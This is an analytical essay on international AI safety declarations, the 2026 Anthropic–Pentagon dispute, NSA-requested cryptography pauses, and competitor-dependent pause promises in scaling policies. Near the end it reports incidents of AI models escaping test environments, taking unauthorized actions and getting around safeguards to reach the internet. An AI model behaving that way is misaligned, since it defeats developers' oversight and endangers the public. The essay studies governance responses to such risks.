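A threshold makes a general worry testable. Governments might agree, for example, that a model crosses the threshold if it lets people with no laboratory training complete most of the steps needed to make a known pathogen. Testers could measure this, and two governments looking at the same result would have to agree on whether the model had crossed the threshold. They might still disagree about what to do next, but much of the hidden disagreement would have come out before anyone was in a hurry.

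The ministers committed to less than the British press release suggested. They said they "plan to collaborate" on thresholds, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. The press release described this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The word "shared" matters because the twenty-seven countries could each propose a different threshold, or merely talk to companies about one, without contradicting the text they signed.

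Nine months later, the Paris statement contained no thresholds and no proposals for any. Its signers praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note[d]" the voluntary commitments launched there. Governments had a forum for this work. Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describe a working group of 29 states, along with international organizations, companies and civil society groups, that met for seven months before the Paris summit to find points of consensus and map the needs of AI governance. That subject was broad enough to include safety frameworks, but it is much easier to map governance needs than to agree on a specific limit.

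The New Delhi Declaration has no thresholds either. India had signed the Seoul ministers' statement, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, clearly knew about the gap. In a foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, written shortly before India hosted the summit, he lists capability thresholds among the practical ways to reduce serious failures and calls global frameworks for managing risk "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

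So the promise produced no agreed threshold, although the ministers can say they never promised one. Officials may have drafted proposals in private, which would arguably satisfy the text. Most existing thresholds come from companies' own safety frameworks. It would be unfair to blame only bad faith, because dangerous capabilities are difficult to measure and the American government changed three weeks before the Paris summit. Still, the promise was a weak constraint if it depended on nobody changing their mind for nine months.

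### Institutes and a scientific report

The summits look better when judged by the institutions governments set up around them. The UK founded the world's first AI Safety Institute at the time of Bletchley. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists its functions as testing advanced models, doing basic safety research, and sharing information with other countries. The United States announced its own institute the same week, and several other governments followed. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to connect such bodies, and an international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Governments acted on this ambition, unlike the one on thresholds, though both were equally loosely worded.

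One likely reason is that members of a network commit to much less. An institute can swap test methods with its foreign counterparts without its government accepting any limit on what domestic companies may build. Most of these institutes also belong to a single government, which can fund them and set their tasks without anyone else's consent.

The same independence lets each government change its institute when it likes. The UK renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after refusing to sign the Paris statement, and told it to concentrate on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks rather than bias. In 2023, the government had given techniques for finding bias in training data as an example of the institute's work. In June 2025, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on helping industry and assessing foreign models.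 The network dropped "safety" from its name that December and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The summits' names changed similarly, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. Kratsios approved of the new names but doubted that they were "much more than cosmetic", because he thought international forums were still too fearful. Both renamed institutes still test models for dangerous capabilities, so a good deal of the original work has survived, although its sponsors now prefer to justify it on grounds of security or competition.

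The scientific report is the clearest joint product. The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared account of what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong, and Bengio and colleagues have published two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before a summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, and the independent writers had full control over its content. The report doesn't recommend policies, and the panel of government nominees gives only technical advice, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to take part.

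The report's second edition lists nominees from China and every other government that signed at Bletchley except the United States. It also covers less than the first, having dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on the newest dangers.

### Which reading fits better

Governments seem to all sign a joint AI statement only if it asks little of them and contains no language that any major government dislikes. The first condition alone could explain Bletchley and New Delhi, and also Seoul if China stayed out because the ministers' text was more demanding. It doesn't explain Paris, where two countries refused a text that demanded almost nothing. By New Delhi, the drafters had met both conditions, but the text had very little substance left.

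Defenders of the summits can argue that bringing officials together and setting deadlines mattered more than the declarations, and that the institutes and the report continued after governments stopped using the same language about safety. This seems right about the report, which would have had less standing if a single government had produced it. It is less convincing about the institutes, because the UK was building its own anyway, though the summits may have led smaller countries to copy it and given all of them a reason to meet.

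Neither achievement shows that a declaration constrained a government. The Bletchley signers put "respective risk-based policies" on their agenda, and the British government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most powerful models. Ritchie and colleagues found that it had not done so by mid-2025. If the host of the first summit could leave this undone without anyone accusing it of breaking its word, the declaration can't have obliged it to do much.

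### No crisis test yet

No crisis has yet tested any of these statements, and they contain hardly any promises that a crisis could make hard to keep. The Bletchley signers, for example, agreed to act "as appropriate". If a model escaped its developer's control and shut down hospitals in three countries, a government that signed could do nothing and say it had judged inaction appropriate.

Wars can't test the statements either. The United States and Iran both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration and were at war soon afterwards, but nothing in the declaration concerns military conduct. A note to the Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits that statement to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits.

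The closest thing to a test was the change of American government in January 2025, which made the United States less willing to cooperate, although cooperation had become no harder. The United States withdrew from the shared language at once but kept its institute. This single case suggests that what a government funds at home and finds useful is more likely to last than what it signs abroad.

Talks between the United States and China may be a more serious test. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Two days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold another dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*,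 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). He wants a channel through which either side can promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system (Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). His article still described the second dialogue as due that month.

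Governments are also still making broader statements. *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* (Stan, 2026) reports an announced agreement among the Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China. Switzerland is due to host the next global summit in Geneva in 2027.

The incident channel is much narrower than any of the summit declarations, but a crisis could actually test it. If an American model broke into Chinese systems, Washington would have to decide whether to tell Beijing. A warning might limit the damage, but it would also reveal that an American company had lost control of a model, and perhaps what the model could do. Officials who wanted to stay quiet could say that the incident wasn't "serious", and without an agreed threshold, Beijing could not cite any text to contradict them.

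## AI companies' shared red lines under government pressure in 2026

No crisis has tested the declarations that governments signed, but in February 2026 the American government forced several AI companies to decide how firmly to keep their own limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow two kinds of use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that OpenAI had the same "red lines". About a day later, OpenAI had an agreement for classified military work and Anthropic had lost its contract.

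These red lines came from each company's own policy, not a joint pledge. Altman described them on CNBC as limits that other companies "also independently agree with", according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The dispute therefore can't show how well a shared commitment would have held. It is better evidence about *y*₀, what AI companies do under pressure when they have made no promises to each other.

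### The dispute by date

Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted other military uses, and Claude was already helping with intelligence analysis and operational planning. The Pentagon wanted a contract without the two exceptions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*).

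Officials threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it refused. The label keeps a supplier's products out of military contracts and is meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging American systems. The government had never publicly applied it to an American company.

The times in this table come from *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, a post by the blogger thezvi, who relied partly on private sources. The date of the Pentagon's last offer comes from a CBS News report relayed by Common Dreams.

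| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24 February | Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, meets Amodei. Officials threaten to cancel Anthropic's contract, designate it a supply-chain risk or use a Cold War law to override its limits. |
| 25 February | The Pentagon sends its "best and final offer". |
| 26 February | The Pentagon sets a deadline of 5:01 p.m. the next day. Amodei publicly refuses. Altman writes to his staff about OpenAI's red lines. |
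| 27 February, morning | Altman sides with Anthropic on CNBC. |
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to wind down. |
| 27 February, 5:14 p.m. | Hegseth announces the designation. |
| 27 February, 9:56 p.m. | OpenAI announces its own agreement with the Pentagon. |
| 28 February | OpenAI publishes part of the contract. |
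| 2 March | OpenAI publishes amendments to it. |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives a formal letter confirming the designation. |

Hegseth claimed that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. That would have been disastrous for the company, since many of its customers and some of its largest investors also work for the military. Anthropic replied in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the law covers only work done under Pentagon contracts. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the formal letter used this narrower scope.

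Altman was negotiating with the Pentagon while he defended Anthropic. In a memo on 26 February, he told staff that the dispute was "an issue for the whole industry" and that OpenAI was seeking its own deal for classified systems, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). But *The New York Times*, as quoted by thezvi, reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had already agreed on a framework when Anthropic's deadline passed.

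### One phrase, two promises

Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even to legal uses of its models. Amodei gave the example of commercial data, noting that the American government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could combine millions of them into a profile of almost anyone. A ban on illegal surveillance would not prevent this, because much of it is legal.

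OpenAI accepted that the Pentagon could use its models for "all lawful purposes". The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bars the military from using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes department policy, so it has some control over when the limit applies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes that the existing policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and such wording makes safety frameworks hard to enforce.

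OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a later change wouldn't loosen it. The published text gives this claim some support, because it dates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to January 2023. But that date appears in a sentence about testing, and the clause on human control has no date.

Three invented cases show where the promises differ:

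| Proposed use | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's terms on 28 February | OpenAI's terms after 2 March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pentagon buys location records and has a model profile a million Americans. | Forbidden | Arguable, because the text bars only "unconstrained" monitoring | Forbidden if deliberate |
| A model chooses targets for drones at a time when no law or policy requires human control. | Forbidden until models are reliable enough | The contract allows it, but OpenAI's technical controls might block it. | No change |
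| The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a model to sort a foreign army's messages. | Allowed | Allowed if it complies with intelligence law | Requires a new agreement |

OpenAI's terms were stricter than Anthropic's in some ways. Its amended contract excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, while Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work. OpenAI also had a third red line, against using its models for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

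Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon could all endorse the two limits in general terms. Parnell wrote that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The disagreement became visible only when somebody had to decide about a particular use. According to Ross Andersen's reporting, which thezvi quotes, the talks with Anthropic failed over the analysis of bulk data about Americans, such as search histories and credit-card transactions.

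This is an unusually clear case of latent disagreement, because the companies shared only a phrase, "the same red lines", and had no common text to interpret. Anthropic understood the phrase as a limit on government requests even when they were lawful, while OpenAI seems to have thought that existing law already prohibited most of what the phrase covered.

### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI argued that its agreement protected the red lines better than Anthropic's original contract. A written ban is hard to enforce if the developer can't see how the customer uses the model. OpenAI therefore kept control of the "safety stack", the software that screens requests and blocks forbidden ones. OpenAI employees with security clearances would work alongside the military, and the company would provide its models only through the cloud, not on computers inside weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told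 staff the government was willing to put OpenAI's red lines in the contract.

Enforcement does matter, since a company that bans a use and never checks may achieve less than one that accepts a looser ban and watches closely. But a developer could ask for both technical controls and a firm contractual limit. Technical controls also leave a lot to OpenAI's judgment, and if it later relaxed its filters under pressure, outsiders might never find out. Bloomberg adds that cloud systems could run automated decisions too, although they are easier to cut off when something goes wrong.

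Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, found it unclear how OpenAI's contract could allow use for any lawful purpose and also contain the limits Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic had rejected a compromise that week because it thought the Pentagon could set the restrictions aside whenever the Pentagon considered this necessary. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" in a leaked internal post and later apologized for the tone.

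On 2 March, OpenAI published two additions to the contract. Under the first, the models "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance. Under the second, the Pentagon understood this to rule out deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data, which covered much of Amodei's example. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) pointed out that the amendments did nothing about autonomous weapons. Words like "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room for surveillance that is a by-product of something else. According to a summary by Briefly, several independent legal experts consulted by *The Atlantic* thought the published terms would probably still let the Pentagon get away with mass surveillance.

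OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation. It had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic. Altman called the designation "an extremely scary precedent". The designation took effect despite these objections, though there is no good reason to doubt that Altman meant what he said.

### Solidarity among employees

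The clearest solidarity with Anthropic came from employees of its competitors Google and OpenAI, who published an open letter on 26 February. They warned that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", and asked their own leaders to refuse to let the government use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human control. Nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed by about the time of OpenAI's deal, according to a report in *The Atlantic* relayed by Hvylya.

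*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter had nearly 900 signatures from employees of the two companies by 10 March. By then, Anthropic had filed two lawsuits against the designation. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing the company would harm American competitiveness in AI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the Pentagon deal.

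None of these people could commit their employers to anything. Google had its own contract to supply AI to the military, and according to the open letter, the Pentagon was pressing it for the terms Anthropic had refused. Tech workers also urged Microsoft and Amazon to follow Anthropic's example, but Nolan notes that both companies had taken over the work on Project Maven, a military project, when Google gave it up after employee protests in 2018.

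Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed that week to put its Grok model on classified networks, and Musk sided with the administration, so the government knew it had a willing supplier.

But experts doubted that Grok was reliable enough, which made OpenAI's decision important. Suppose the benefit to the Pentagon of making an example of Anthropic was 5, and the harm from losing Claude was 8 without a good replacement and 2 with one. The Pentagon would then punish Anthropic only if it had the replacement. With these invented numbers, OpenAI's agreement would have made the punishment worthwhile, even though Altman wanted to calm the dispute. A promise by OpenAI and Google not to take over Anthropic's work might have protected Anthropic better than statements about shared principles, but such a promise between competitors could get them into trouble under antitrust law.

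### The lawsuits

The courts have split over the designations. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

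The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A future administration could use that argument against a company that updates its filters in a way the military dislikes, including OpenAI, whose protections depend on the same kind of ability.

### The three views and the Pentagon dispute

The view that pledges mainly display unity fits OpenAI's conduct fairly well. OpenAI endorsed Anthropic's position in general terms, then accepted a contract based on a much looser interpretation of those terms. It never had to renounce the red lines, because they were vague enough to fit the contract. A joint pledge in the same words would probably have allowed OpenAI to do the same.

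Anthropic's conduct is harder for this view to explain. Under the earlier rule about costs and reputation, a company is punished for breaking its promise, but the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic for keeping one. Anthropic kept its limits anyway, in the same week that it loosened its scaling policy. The direct cost was modest, since the contract was worth $200 million and Kahn reports that the company expected revenue of at least $18 billion in 2026, but the designation put much more at risk. Anthropic had not promised its rivals anything, so its refusal shows that a company can hold to its own limit, but does not show that a shared pledge can make it do so.

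OpenAI's amendments offer some support for the view that pledges work through reputation. OpenAI employees and outsiders could quote Altman's public statement, and the company changed its contract within three days. Altman conceded that the timing of the deal didn't "look great". Critics might have forced the same changes even if he had never mentioned red lines, because domestic surveillance is unpopular anyway. But Altman's claim to share Anthropic's limits made it much easier to accuse OpenAI of abandoning them. Reputation also affected Anthropic's choice. O'Brien and Toropin thought that if Anthropic gave in, it could have lost the trust of the talented people who had joined because of its safety promises.

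The argument that unity is useful in itself had the least support in this case, though the case was a poor test of it. The Pentagon was already talking to companies that might give in, so a show of unity was unlikely to deter it. Altman's statement of support could not mislead officials who were negotiating with him, but it may have misled Anthropic and the employees who wrote the open letter, since both had reason to hope that OpenAI would hold out for the same terms.

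A signed pact might have helped by making the companies agree on what "mass surveillance" meant before any of them was under pressure. OpenAI might have refused to sign once it saw the definition, but Anthropic would then at least have known in advance that it was alone.

### The pause in cryptography research

In late 2026 the government again asked AI companies to change their plans, this time by holding back. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked them to pause this work, but that it was unclear whether all of them did. A day later, a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two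 unnamed sources as saying that all three had paused. Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google's research had almost stopped in November.

On 30 November, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had paused work on potential cryptography breakthroughs, and on 3 December *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused work at the NSA's request, according to Geo News. Between the two reports, on 2 December, the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, backed the call, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost much of its value that week.

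On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement. They said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used encryption, which posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. The statement was partly meant to calm people down, and the government released a supporting one the same day. It also contained some commitments:

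| What the companies said they were doing | Can an outsider check it? |
| --- | --- |
| Moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner | Partly, because outsiders can see which encryption a public website uses |
| Restricting access to the findings and tightening security around their most capable models | No |
| Keeping their methods and exact discovery timelines unpublished | Yes, if they publish them |
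| Adding safeguards so that their models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography | For models on sale, but not for internal ones |

The statement defended testing models for this ability as "best practice" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It didn't mention a pause or a request for one, although both companies had reportedly stopped such research. It also gave no rule for who may see the findings and no test of whether the new safeguards work. Google, which had reportedly paused too, didn't sign it.

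People who hold the display view usually expect companies to promise more in public than they do in private. If the Reuters report is right, these companies did more in private than they promised in public, because the statement did not include the part of their restraint that required them to give something up. Someone who judged them only by the statement would underestimate how much they had changed. But the companies changed at a government's request, so this is weak evidence that companies can restrain each other.

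Reputation can't explain the pause, because hardly anyone outside the companies and the government knew about it when it began. Expectations about rivals might explain part of it, since a company could pause more comfortably if it knew that the NSA had asked its competitors to do the same. But the reported dates suggest that Anthropic stopped about a month before Google, so this reassurance was probably incomplete. A public promise to pause would have given each company better evidence about the others, but it would also have shown foreign governments that American companies were close to something important.

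Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was critical that the companies act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord" signed in September. A vague pledge can gain some force this way, because an official can quote it when he wants something. But the vagueness also lets the official decide afterwards what acting responsibly required, and a company that disagreed would have little in the text to rely on.

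According to Geo News, the NSA is considering firmer rules that might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Altman said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. The security expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the rules are bound to fail because foreign AI companies would do the same research. One of the Reuters sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic's pause had lasted nearly two months by then.

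## What happens to a promise to stop when rivals keep going

In the cryptography case, companies reportedly paused because the government asked them to. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had promised to stop without being asked if they couldn't keep a model's risks below their own limits. This is the strongest promise in any of the shared AI pledges, because a company that kept it might have to abandon an expensive model while its competitors carried on.

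### Who decides that the time has come

Before a company stops, somebody has to answer four questions:

1. How much risk is too much?
2. How dangerous is this model?
3. Do the safeguards bring the danger below the limit?
4. If they don't, will the company stop?

At Seoul, the signers left all four questions to the company that built the model. A company that wants to continue rarely has to break its promise openly, because it can answer one of the earlier questions more leniently. The pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic, to conclude that a model had not crossed the next threshold, bore on the question "How dangerous is this model?"

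The Seoul promise also does not settle whether a limit applies to the total risk or only to the risk a company adds. Suppose a model would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 3%. A company that had set a limit of 2% would have to stop. But if a rival has released an equally dangerous model, the chance is already 3%, and a company that counts only the risk it adds can release its own model and say that it added almost nothing. The Seoul text makes no exception for careless rivals, but signers set their own limits, so a company can write that exception into its limit.

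### Exceptions for careless competitors

Anthropic had such an exception from the beginning, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how it grew. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, in October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the American government to act.

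OpenAI added a similar provision to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The provision lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2025 includes a broader warning that the company's adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

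In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It kept the safeguards already in place, but it now presents others, such as protection against theft by the most capable states, only as recommendations for the whole industry.

Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors were careless. Under the new policy, it begins with looser safeguards and tightens them if competitors tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is most of the time, because that uncertainty used to be a reason to stay strict and now leaves the company free to continue.

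### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Anthropic now makes three promises that depend on what its competitors do. They appear in the same form in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and in version 3.4, from July. A "highly capable" model here means one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What triggers the promise | What Anthropic promises |
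| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. | To match or exceed those competitors' overall level of safety, and to delay until it does |
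| A competitor has a better measure | It has strong evidence that the measure is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic judges all this evidence itself and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If their case for continuing rests heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must also approve. Outside reviewers can criticize the decision in public but can't stop it.

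The promise to delay when in the lead is weaker than it looks, because the lead shrinks during the delay. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead, counts a lead of more than three months as significant, and needs ten months to make its models safe enough. It would wait six months, until its lead fell to three, and then resume with four months of safety work unfinished.

A more serious gap arises when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Neither promise to delay applies then, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures. This is the situation in which people most wanted a promise to stop. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the three promises don't cover. An employee could quote that sentence in a meeting, but the company could consider a pause and decide against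 it without breaking its word.

### The argument over a lone pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the main argument for the change, which is that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

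The argument depends on how much better the careful company is and on whether anyone would follow it. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gave illustrative numbers. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when your company moves quickly but only 60% when someone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

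But these numbers assume that nobody follows. Let *q* be the chance that a lone pause persuades everyone to slow down, and suppose things would then go well 95% of the time. Stopping is the better choice when

95*q* + 60(1 − *q*) > 80, or *q* > 57%

If the rival is nearly as careful, with a 75% chance of success instead of 60%, *q* only has to be a little over 25%. A company that overrates its own carefulness will therefore be too reluctant to stop, and companies have obvious reasons to overrate it.

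Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have led others to act. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies going ahead won't get the same reaction. Even so, they came to regard the change fairly favorably, because they preferred an honest admission to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old exception for competitors would have let it continue anyway. Using that exception would also have given the company a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot.

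This is a reasonable defense of the new policy, but it also gives considerable support to the view that pledges are mainly display. Many readers had taken the old promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, is about broken promises and trust. If the promise was never likely to hold, Anthropic benefited for more than two years from readers' belief that it was binding.

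Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They noted that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Their complaint that Anthropic wasn't pushing hard enough for regulation has less force now that its chief executive has proposed a law with five elements, including required audits and limits on how quickly AI may be used to improve AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026).

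Anthropic wants to stay near the front so that competitors will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this also makes competitors race faster, and that spreading those practices isn't worth a faster race if they aren't good enough for the most powerful systems.

### Whether everyone can end up waiting

If every company promises to be careful once its rivals are, each can keep its promise forever without anyone becoming more careful. An invented example shows how much the wording matters. Three companies have safeguards rated from 1 to 5, and all three adopt the same rule:

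| Rule that all three adopt | Company A | Company B | Company C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting levels) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| "I may drop to the level of my least careful rival." | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "I'll match a rival's better measure if it costs me no more." | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| "I'll go to 5 once every rival is at 5." | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| "I'll go to 5 on 1 March if all of us sign this promise." | 5 | 5 | 5 |

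The rule about waiting for every rival is hard to make work. If company A goes to 5 without waiting, B still waits for C, and C waits for B. All but one of the companies have to move without waiting before the last one follows under the rule. If the rule were "once any rival is at 5", company A could bring in the other two by itself.

Anthropic's promise to match competitors with strong safety measures works like the rule about waiting for every rival. Its promise to copy a better measure works like the matching rule, which can spread the best existing practice but can't improve on it. OpenAI's provision lets it weaken its safety measures, although it promises to keep them stronger than the careless rival's.

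Anthropic's requirements for a joint pause are similarly demanding. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the company thought several leading developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. These requirements are sensible, but they mean that one company that refuses to stop or can't be inspected is enough to keep all the others going.

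In 2026, companies slowed down without waiting for everyone else, which counts against the bleakest version of this argument. Heath (2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) reported that OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Both companies' models had taken unauthorized actions during tests. Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*) reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet.

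These pauses fit the idea that a frightening accident makes slowing down easier, but they were short. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had already signed a letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow development if needed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Neither Nolan nor Lotz mentions the Seoul commitments when explaining why anyone paused.

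### Anthropic meets its threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold that makes a model "highly capable" under its policy. The threshold concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The company had changed the definition twice that year:

| Version | When Anthropic counts the threshold as met |
| --- | --- |
| 3.0, February | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. |
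| 3.1, April | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or the company sees or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without AI's help. |
| 3.4, July | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much. |

Suppose AI tools double the speed of research while a shortage of chips halves it. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, which could meet the April definition, but no faster than before, which doesn't meet the July definition. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it wanted to detect self-reinforcing progress, and that a steady overall pace would be a reason to expect that pace to continue. That is a fair technical point, but the new definition also made the threshold harder to cross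 shortly before Anthropic crossed it, and outsiders had no say in the change.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that companies must slow down. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. METR, which tests AI models independently, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

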